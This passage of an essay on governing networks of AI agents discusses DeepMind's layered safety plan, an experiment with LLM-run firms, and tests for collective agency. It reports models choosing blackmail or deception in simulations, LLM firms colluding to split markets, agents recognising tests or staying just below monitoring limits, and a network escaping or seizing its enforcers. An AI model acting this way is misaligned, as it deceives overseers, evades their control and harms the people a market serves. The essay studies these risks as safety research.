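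But they can't show that it would fail, either. Institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. The comparison with rentier states therefore supports a warning about incentives better than a forecast. It also suggests that people would do better to secure their legal and political position before they lose their economic one.

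Another objection is that AI might not keep improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technology progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, which for now all need a fairly stable society. Mass unemployment or political unrest caused by AI could interrupt its progress. The drift might then stop itself, though perhaps only through a serious crisis, and could resume once order returned.

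Most of the support for the idea of gradual disempowerment comes from reasoning about incentives and from historical comparison, so measurements would help. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. A steady rise in these figures would not prove that people had lost control, because a company can hand over thousands of decisions and still be able to take them back. A better test would be whether companies and governments do take decisions back from AI when handing them over turns out badly, and how much they lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to be a serious obstacle, since a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind others that don't. They therefore regard limits on AI influence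 mostly as stopgaps and don't think anyone yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the drift.

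## The view that its goals can be shaped by design

Critch traces the drift to competition and Hendrycks to selection, and people can influence both. On a more hopeful view, they could steer a network through the training that gives each part its goals and the rules for how the parts deal with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sets out a detailed plan for the rules. The team doesn't think that training each part well is enough, but their plan depends on it.

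### Training the parts

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on examples of good answers and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. To save human labour, some developers have an AI system make the comparisons, guided by written principles. Some developers also reward each step of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

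Like the agent that kept collecting keys, a model trained this way may end up with a goal its developers didn't intend. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, add that a capable model may knowingly override its principles. They cite simulations in which leading models chose blackmail or deception when these seemed useful, while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules.

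Developers' safety reports show how confident they are in this training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

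In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, but it gives little support to the idea that developers can reliably choose a model's goals.

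That limit is rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a separate METR investigation found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Better models may also be harder to test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic admits its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

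### A patchwork of specialists

Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive as a single system whose developer can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that can together do every task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. This builds on Drexler's idea of AI services.

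In their example, four agents produce a financial report. The first takes the request and divides up the work. It assigns a second agent to search for market news and company filings, and a third to extract figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. A fourth, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

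Customers may prefer such groups because the strongest general model costs too much for most jobs, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication protocols let an agent that lacks a skill find and hire one that has it, even from another company. General ability might then build up gradually. It might also appear suddenly, if someone introduced a much better program for dividing work among existing agents. That program would be the missing ingredient in Bostrom's picture of an internet that suddenly becomes intelligent.

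Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as handling physical objects. Heylighen expected people to control the global brain because they were part of it, but people in this network would control very little.

The prediction depends partly on individual models remaining uneven in their abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have since improved quickly, and one agent that can search the web and run code can now do all four jobs in the example. The argument from cost still holds, and so does most of the plan, which Tomašev and colleagues also intend for networks in which every member is generally intelligent.

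Patchwork AGI is a claim about ability, and a group of agents can be very capable without having goals of its own. The four agents need not share any aim beyond the client's request. Tomašev and colleagues do allow that such a group may develop motives that its members lack, as a company can.

### How anyone would notice

A patchwork may have no single owner and no release date, so nobody would have an obvious moment to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. The financial report would be one such problem in one subject. Monitors would track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability.

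Tomašev and colleagues would also study which agents work together. Suppose 10,000 agents change partners from week to week, and 50 of them then start sending most of their work to one another and keep doing so for months. They would treat this stable cluster as a possible "intelligence core". The cluster would be more worrying if it also became much better at hard problems and was gathering computing power. Such clusters are harder to trace than groups of people, because owners can copy or delete agents and agents can create assistants to act for them.

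Neither sign has an agreed threshold. A busy cluster might just be an accounts department working efficiently. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change may be continuous, in which case monitors would have to track how fast the abilities of groups were growing instead of waiting for the network to cross a threshold.

### Four layers of defence

No single safeguard is likely to be enough, so the DeepMind plan has four layers. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade work, including what they can access, what they pay for and what they can lose. The second is the safety of each agent. Before entering the market, an agent would have to meet standards for alignment and resistance to manipulation, and authorised people would have to be able to interrupt it.

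The third layer is monitoring and oversight. Software would follow transactions that are too fast for people to check, independent human overseers would have the power to intervene, and teams of people and AI systems would attack the market to find its weaknesses. The fourth layer is outside regulation. A court might hold a group of agents liable as a single body, as it does a company, because there may be no single agent responsible for what the group did. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls, and governments could limit how much computing power any group holds.

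Most of the plan's new ideas are in the market layer. Insulation, for example, limits what agents can reach. The agent that searches for news would send its request through a gateway that gave access only to approved sources. The agent that runs code would run it inside the market, cut off from banks and power stations. If the first agent then tried to buy shares based on the report, a person would have to approve the purchase.

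Agents are useful only because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They also warn that a capable network could manipulate the people who approve its actions, or send them more requests than they could check. In response, they propose starting with narrow uses and finding out by experiment which designs work.

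A system of reputation and deposits gives agents something to lose. Each agent registers a cryptographic key, which works as a signature that others can't forge, and the register ties the key to the agent's legal owner. Any agent it helps to create is registered in the same way. An agent's record then follows it from job to job. Without the register, an owner could abandon a disgraced agent and start again under a new name, or create a thousand agents to vouch for one another. Before taking a job that could do serious damage, an agent pays a deposit into an account it can't control. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance pool. The market can also cancel the agent's credentials and freeze its other deposits.

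Charges for harm work like a tax on pollution. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, but loses nothing itself. To prevent this, software would compare each new entry with the existing ones and charge a high fee for one that was 95% redundant, but a low fee for one that was new and verifiable.

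Suppose adding a duplicate is worth 2 cents to the agent and costs the others 5 cents in extra searching. With no fee, the agent adds it and the network loses 3 cents overall. With a fee of 5 cents, the agent leaves it out, whether or not its goals include the others' welfare. But somebody has to estimate the harm, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that the estimate would have to vary with the problem, because redundancy is sometimes useful. They also consider a very small tax on every exchange between agents, to discourage endless automated haggling.

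Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones, which is close to Vinge's objection to built-in rules. The plan would counter this with safety certificates that let agents charge higher prices. That would work only if customers had a reason to pay more, for example because they would bear the losses from an accident or their insurers required certified agents.

### An experiment with enforced rules

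Pierucci and colleagues developed their proposal in response to the DeepMind plan. They argue that people should worry less about which instructions produce obedient answers and more about which surroundings make obedience an agent's best choice. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on simulated firms run by language models.

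Their rules are a "governance graph", a public list of the standings a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. Each rule specifies whom it covers, what it requires, what counts as a breach and what follows. One rule requires every firm to decide its output independently. Evidence that a firm has not done so changes its standing from active to warned. Further breaches lead to fines and then suspension. The fines rise from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of better conduct earn a credit that reduces the fine, and warnings and suspensions expire.

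A program called the Oracle searches public market data for breaches of the published rules. Another, the Controller, imposes only the penalties that those rules allow and records each one in a permanent log. A firm sees its current standing before each round and makes its own decisions, which neither program changes.

In each round, two firms decide how much to produce of two products, and higher output lowers the price. Both can gain by leaving one product to the other, even if they never communicate. The experiment copied a market from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was

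P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total output of that product. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with their cheaper products reversed. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, each earns about 1,444 a round and both prices are about 63. If each makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, each earns 1,800 and both prices rise to 70. Dividing the market is therefore worth about 356 a round to each firm.

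Penalties remove the temptation if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from dividing the market, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss if it does. Taking each round by itself, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm only if it has at least a 56% chance of having to pay. A 75% fine is 1,350 and deters it at a chance of about 26%. In the earlier example of the agent that could prevent its own shutdown, a penalty of this kind would raise c, the cost of resisting, without changing what the agent wanted.

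GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. The researchers tested three conditions, with 90 runs each: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and rules enforced by the Oracle and Controller. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product.

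| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was higher under the ban, with a score of 3.60 instead of 2.93. But the ban was only an instruction that nobody had trained the models to follow, so its failure is not evidence that training fails.

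Enforcement seemed to restrain the models without making them law-abiding. The Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The researchers scored the results on specialisation and dominance, which the Oracle also monitored. Two firms could do well on both measures and still keep prices high if each held back its output of both products. Total profits were about 16% lower than with no rules, but fines may explain part of the fall, so it doesn't reliably show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of a real economy.

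The experiment is still good evidence that people can change the outcome a group of agents reaches without changing any agent's goals. Each firm still pursued profit, but the market moved closer to ordinary competition. This shapes goals only in a limited sense, and Bostrom's worry about a network that cooperates only while it benefits from doing so applies here too.

### Who would enforce the rules

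In the experiment, one institution could see every firm's output and suspend any firm. Nobody can do this across the internet, where an owner can run an agent on a private computer without registering it. Tomašev and colleagues would bar unregistered agents from the market, cutting them off from all its customers. This would be a strong incentive to register unless a large rival market had looser rules. They therefore want countries to adopt common standards and check that others follow them, so that there are no safe havens. Vinge thought such an agreement was impossible.

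An enforcer powerful enough to be effective would also be a target for takeover. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could seize the central systems and disable them or use them as weapons. Spreading authority among several bodies would reduce this danger but make enforcement harder. Tomašev and colleagues call for arrangements to keep the enforcers accountable and incorruptible, but leave the design of those arrangements to future work.

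### Layers that fail together

Four layers protect people much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing to stop a certain disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of each layer's 10% comes from a single weakness that defeats all of them at once, the chance of total failure is about 5%, or 1 in 20, which is 500 times higher.

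Several weaknesses could have this effect. Software in the monitoring layer would rely on records that the market layer produces, so an agent that kept its dealings out of those records would evade both layers. Certification and later attack tests would both be less reliable if agents could recognise a test. The same few companies might also supply the models that run the agents, judge their work and watch for trouble. Tomašev and colleagues say groups of agents have an advantage because many may be copies of one model, and copies have fewer conflicts with one another. But an overseer that is also a copy may share their faults or favour them.

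Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. They want independent bodies to supply the AI judges and several separate groups of people to oversee the market. That would help with the problem of shared models, but less with missing records. Nobody has yet built all four layers and measured how often they fail together, so the plan gives no good estimate of how much protection they would provide.

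### Rules for a network that changes itself

A safety certificate describes an agent as it was on the day of the test. If the agent later rewrites itself, it keeps its key, owner and reputation, but the test results may no longer apply. Tomašev and colleagues want examiners to retest agents periodically. In a network that changes quickly, examiners would need to retest an agent after every important modification, and somebody would have to decide which modifications were important.

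The plan has stronger measures for sudden change. If some agents began creating new agents quickly or taking over computing power, automatic controls would isolate them and limit their resources. In an emergency, operators could disable the tools agents use to modify themselves. Barriers between parts of the market would also slow the spread of new abilities. For example, an agent that runs code could reach private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. These measures would work only while agents depended on tools that the operators controlled. Omohundro expected capable systems to look for ways around such barriers.

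Agents may also learn the rules well enough to exploit them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, so they want monitors to change the limits and keep some of them secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish their rules because a penalty deters only agents that expect it. The two approaches can be combined to some extent, as tax authorities do when they publish the penalties for fraud but not how they choose whom to audit. However, the rules in the experiment could not change during a run, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the question of how an institution should safely revise its rules to later research.

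Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and slow down exchanges between agents but can't reliably read what happens inside a model. That advantage lasts only while the work stays divided among agents. A tax on every exchange would give agents a reason to merge into one model that did all the work itself, just as a company may stop using outside suppliers when they become expensive. The plan's limits on computing power would prevent some mergers and help preserve the rivals that, on Tarsney's account, make seeking power risky. But those limits would not stop a merger if the merged model needed less computing power than the agents it replaced.

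## When a network counts as one agent

If a group of specialised agents merged into one model, the result would clearly be one agent. It is harder to say whether a network is one agent when its parts stay separate, and philosophers have long asked much the same question about firms, states and crowds. Omohundro's argument that a system will resist shutdown applies to the whole network only if the whole network has a goal. Drexler expects no such goal, and Critch advises against treating runaway economic processes as agents. If they are right, the network has no goals of its own to change, and people can change only the goals of its parts or the rules between them.

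### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing really has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this method with two others. On the physical stance, someone works out when an alarm clock will ring from the physics of its parts. On the design stance, they assume that the clock works as its makers intended and read the alarm time off the dial, which is easier. On the intentional stance, they work out what a thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. In chess, this often fails to identify the exact move, but it may narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen.

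Dennett saw that the test might count too many things as agents. Someone could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already and chose the lectern's beliefs to fit. The intentional stance is justified only when it lets people predict what they couldn't predict before.

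Another worry is that agency would then depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised it by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and so would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who sees the order as an order knows what these movements have in common. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact. Engineers who could trace every message in a network might likewise overlook a goal that the messages served. The fact that people find it handy to talk about what the internet wants also proves little, since an electrician once explained lightning to Dennett in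 the same way, by saying that it wants to find the best way to ground.

### Firms and crowds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a group to be an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that they treat three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. List (2021) restates them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. The group must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on those preferences in light of how it represents things.

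A supermarket chain plausibly meets all three. Its sales reports and forecasts represent how things are, its profit targets represent its goals, and its managers order stock and open shops accordingly. If the chief executive resigns, the reports and targets remain, and a successor carries on. A crowd of pedestrians outside the shop has no beliefs or desires of its own, though each person in it does, and List thinks that calling the crowd an agent would explain nothing. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. The trade union that called the strike could count as an agent, because it has policies and officials and outlasts the dispute.

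Members of a group agent needn't agree with one another. A firm's board may be divided even when the firm's behaviour makes sense only as the pursuit of profit. But the firm needs a way to turn its members' opinions into a consistent position. Simple majority voting on connected questions can fail to produce one, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

List argues that economists and political scientists can't explain firms and states without treating them as agents, and that this gives a provisional reason to believe that group agents are real. He takes successfully predicting something by treating it as an agent as evidence that it is one, while Dennett thinks being an agent consists only of being predictable in this way. On List's view, inspectors might find a network's goal by finding what stores it, such as a shared memory or a program that divides up the work, while on Dennett's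 they could just observe how the network behaves. Looking for a stored goal may still be worthwhile, because it would be much easier to correct.

### A causal test

Neither philosopher gives a precise way to tell whether a group passes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea of successful prediction into mathematics. It describes a system by its variables, such as an action and its result, and by the rule that determines each variable. An agent's rule is its policy. If the other rules change, for example so that one action is less likely to succeed, a part of the system that pursues a goal will change its policy whenever the old one no longer serves that goal. A part is therefore an agent with a given goal if, whatever rules govern everything else, its policy is a rational way to pursue that goal.

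Let c be the context, meaning the rules for everything else, let f(c) be the policy that the part uses in that context, and let U be a utility function. On the ordinary view that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the part is an agent if

f(c) ∈ arg max E[U | s, c] for every context c.

The right-hand side is the set of policies s with the highest expected utility in context c. Because the condition must hold for every context, a part that happens to do well in present conditions could still fail the test.

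To decide whether a group is a collective agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model, which includes every member, with a simpler one in which a single agent makes the decision. One translation, τ, converts detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by turning a thousand votes into one result. Another, ω, converts changes in the detailed rules into changes in the simple rules. The simple model is valid if, for every change y that ω covers,

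P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y)),

where V stands for the detailed variables and V\* for the simple ones. In words, it makes no difference whether one changes the real system and then summarises what happens, or summarises the change first and asks the one-agent model. If the decision-maker in a valid simple model is an agent by the earlier definition, the group counts as a collective agent.

This is a stricter requirement than fitting past behaviour. It also suits the question of control, because correcting or stopping a network means changing part of it and relying on a prediction of how the rest will react.

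### Actor and critic

The clearest example is a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy. The other, the actor, picks the action with the highest predicted reward. High rewards don't raise the critic's score, and the actor responds only to the critic's predictions, so neither part is maximising the reward.

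Suppose the system chooses between two delivery routes. The chance of a reward is 90% if the parcel arrives on time and 20% if it is late. Route A is on time 30% of the time and route B 60%. An accurate critic predicts that the chance of a reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for B, so the actor takes B. If roadworks cut B's chance of being on time to 10%, the prediction for B falls to 0.27 and the actor switches to A. A single agent whose goal was the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all values of these probabilities, so the actor and critic together are a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

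Examining the parts separately would give the wrong answer. By a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have any incentive to influence whether parcels arrive on time, yet the pair plainly steers towards on-time delivery. In an earlier paper, Kenton and colleagues suggested that a one-agent diagram might describe such a system, but they gave no argument for it.

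The proof assumes that the critic adjusts perfectly to new conditions. A real critic learns from experience, so the pair might keep taking route B for a while after the roadworks began. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict the effect of tampering with the critic. An engineer who trained the critic to predict something other than the reward would give the pair a new goal without modifying the actor directly. A collective goal may therefore be easy to change if people can find the part that determines it.

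### Sharing a goal and acting as one

Agents with the same goal do not always form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an example of two agents that share one utility function. In an everyday version, two office programs must each choose a file format. The shared payoff is 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. Once both use the old format, neither can raise the payoff by switching alone, so they may stay there indefinitely. A single agent controlling both programs would always choose the new format. The one-agent model is therefore not valid, because it predicts only one of the two outcomes the pair could settle on.

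If each program instead chooses on the correct assumption that the other will respond in the best way, both choose the new format, and the pair counts as one agent. Many copies of a model could therefore share a goal and still not act as one agent, depending on how they reason about each other. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may deal with their own copies or have access to one another's parameters. Either might help them avoid getting stuck, which is a reason not to assume that AI groups will be as badly coordinated as human ones.

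### Countries as agents

Nor do the members of a collective agent need to share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which citizens vote on how much pollution, q, their own country will produce. Each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers lowered the value of a for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the five countries' votes would settle.

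They then tried to predict the results with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Such a country does best by choosing

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

For example, if A/B is 10 and D/B is 0.1, the country pollutes 3 units when the world total is 20 and 2.5 units when the total is 25. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict how citizens' new preferences affected each country's A/B, then tested its predictions on 500 more sets.

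They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it best for them to report honestly, and the country adopts the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the levels that citizens prefer. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The fixed forecast in the table assumes that pollution stays where it was before anyone's preferences changed. The errors are averages, summed over the five countries.

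| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of fixed forecast | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first result was bound to be good because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the simple model assumes, so it mainly confirms that the method works. The median voting result is more informative, because a country that votes this way need not behave as if it had a single utility function, yet it nearly did. When a random citizen decides, each country has a clear purpose on any one occasion but no lasting purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues interpret the poor result for this rule more cautiously, as a sign that the right translation is hard to learn.

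The fixed forecast is a weak baseline because it doesn't account for the changes. A neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. The simulation therefore shows that the agent model can be accurate, but not that it is indispensable, as List's argument requires it to be. It also shows that the rules connecting a group's members can determine whether the group acts as one, since the citizens were the same people throughout.

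### Agency that comes too cheaply

The definition of an agent can fit anything, because a utility function may give every outcome the same number. All policies are then equally good, and whatever a thing does is its best choice. By this standard a stone is a perfectly rational agent. This is a mathematical version of the problem Dennett illustrated with a lectern. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a description yields no false predictions only because it yields no substantial ones.

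To fix this, they define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the stone and the lectern, but not everything it should. A lamp whose switch works in dry climates but corrodes in damp ones still qualifies, because the rule connecting the switch to the light depends on the climate, and both rules are optimal if the lamp's utility function is constant. A claim that a network has a goal is therefore worth testing only if the proposed utility function rules out much of what the network might otherwise do.

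Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if every part that contributes to its decision keeps the same rule however the rules elsewhere change. The parts may still react to events. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold, but it would go on applying the same rule even if someone rewired the building so that turning on the heating opened the windows. Since the rewiring doesn't change any thermostat's rule, it can't change the joint rule of a hundred thermostats.

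The result also requires every possible change to the simple model's rules to correspond to some change in the real system. The simple model must also distinguish any inputs to the decision that the detailed model distinguishes. Suppose a heater runs gently at 18 degrees and at full power at 10, but the simple model records both temperatures as "cold". In a harsher winter, "cold" will more often lead to full power, so the heater will seem to have changed its policy when only the weather has changed.

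This gives Drexler some support, because he wanted the software in use to stay fixed between updates. But his development services change the software in response to results, so the condition fails over a longer period. A network whose parts rewrite themselves to suit their surroundings violates the condition almost by definition. The theorem is more useful for narrow safety arguments. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like it could help show that AI systems meant to check each other, such as two models debating before a judge, have not begun working together.

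### Kelly's superorganism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to make the idea of a living internet testable well before this mathematics existed. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (Kelly, 2008), he proposes that all the world's connected computers form a superorganism, which he calls the One Machine, with behaviour of its own. His comparison is with a beehive, which keeps itself at a steady temperature although no single bee can. He described four levels that such a thing might pass through and made a prediction for each:

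- As a manufactured superorganism, it would keep growing, and its energy use per kilogram would approach that of living things.
- As an autonomous one, it would show more feedback loops and more self-similar patterns of traffic, which look alike at large and small scales.
- As a smart one, it would learn more languages, answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off.
- As a conscious one, it would develop a map of itself that helped to control it, and a sense of what was not itself.

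Kelly guessed that the One Machine had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. His main evidence for autonomy was that internet traffic had become self-similar, unlike the old telephone traffic, which followed a simpler random pattern. He took this as a sign of internal feedback, but acknowledged that people disputed whether it meant the system was optimising anything. Part of the feedback comes from protocols that make computers send less data when lines are busy. These protocols follow fixed rules, as a thermostat does, and many parts of this kind can together produce impressive regularities without forming an agent.

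Many of the predictions for the smart level have come true. Online systems now translate more languages and answer far more questions than they did in 2008. But anyone who thought of the internet as a useful tool owned by ambitious companies would have predicted the same. Kelly wrote that "el Goog", his collective name for the large cloud services, was seeking energy by building power plants. But Google's managers wanted cheap electricity, and a single firm is already an agent on List's account. Treating the superorganism as an agent adds no predictions beyond those we can make by treating the firms as agents, so it is closer to the lectern than to the chess player.

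Kelly's best suggestion for testing the conscious level is that, if the network had a map of itself, researchers could disturb the map and see whether the rest of the network was disturbed. If the network were only many firms and machines, there would be no reason to expect this intervention to cause a network-wide reaction. Kelly did not say how anyone would recognise the map. The same procedure would also work for a suspected goal, which may be easier to specify.

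### Measuring today's networks

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured whether groups of AI agents act as more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were not told the group's size, only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they had to take on different roles.

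One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. V is the group's error in a given round, and Xₖ is agent k's contribution to it. A positive S means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do, even added together.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first gave agents only the rules of the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Pooled results showed signs of group-level structure in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a 5% significance test, no more than expected by chance. The behaviour of small sets of agents reliably predicted where the whole group was heading only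 in the third condition, and those groups were not significantly more successful at the game.

So a short instruction can affect how far a group behaves as a unit, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to shape networks by design. But the study covers only one simple game, and a group can be integrated without having a goal. Riedl warns that similar structure appears in very simple systems, including models of contagion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "emergent collective agency" broadly enough to include groups with new capabilities but no new goals.

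A decisive test would compare two forecasts of the network's behavior. The first would be based on how the individual agents behave, which is unusually practical to measure with language models. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a situation to an agent and repeat the question until they know how often it gives each answer, though every variable they leave out may cause errors. The second would model the network as one agent with a particular utility function, which the researchers would have to choose in advance. They would then change conditions in ways that neither model had seen.

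If a cluster of 50 agents seems to be gathering computing power, the operator of the market could test whether it acts as one agent by doubling the price of computing for ten of them. If each agent serves only its own client, those ten should buy less, and the other forty should have little reason to buy more. If the cluster acts as one, the forty should buy more and pass the extra to the ten, even when reselling earns them nothing and their own clients lose out. The operator could then block those transfers and see whether the cluster finds another way to maintain its total computing power. One such result could have many explanations, but repeated results would be hard to explain without a common goal.

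The cluster could count as one agent even if the forecast from the parts succeeded. With perfect measurements, that forecast would predict everything, as Nozick's Martians could. The case for a collective agent would be that a model with one goal and few assumptions predicted the cluster's reactions about as well as a model of 50 separate agents, and much better than a simple model without goals. Whether the cluster is one agent might also be a matter of degree, as it was for the simulated countries.

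Even a clear positive result would not show whose goal it was. *Risks and Controls* describes how one party can carry out a coordinated strategy through many identities that look independent. Fifty agents controlled this way would easily pass the test, but the remedy would be to find their owner. A negative result would apply only to the goals and changes that the researchers had tried. The operator of a market can run such an experiment by varying its prices, but nobody can run one on the whole internet, or on a global brain of the kind Schneider describes, whose parts nobody can list.

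## Whether well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole

If nobody can experiment on a whole network, the obvious alternative is to examine its parts and work out what they will do together. The discursive dilemma is a reason to doubt that this will always work, even for someone who knows exactly what every part thinks. Suppose three AI agents review the actions that a network proposes. The network should go ahead only if its client has authorised the action (P) and it will harm nobody else (Q). The agents disagree about one case:

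| | P: authorised | Q: harmless | P and Q: go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A network of three agents might be set up to act only if P and Q are both true. If one agent accepts both, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q, each agent is consistent, yet a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q and a majority rejects "P and Q". What the network does then depends on how it combines their answers. If the agents vote on P and Q separately and a program draws the conclusion, the network acts even though two of the three agents think it shouldn't. If they vote only on whether to act, the network holds back, but no majority agrees on the reason. An inspector who asked each agent for a verdict and counted two refusals could easily be wrong about what the network would do.

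The dilemma is fairly common when opinions are mixed. If each of three agents is equally likely to say yes or no to each question, independently of everything else, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of answers produce it. That is about 9%, and the figure approaches 25% as the group grows.

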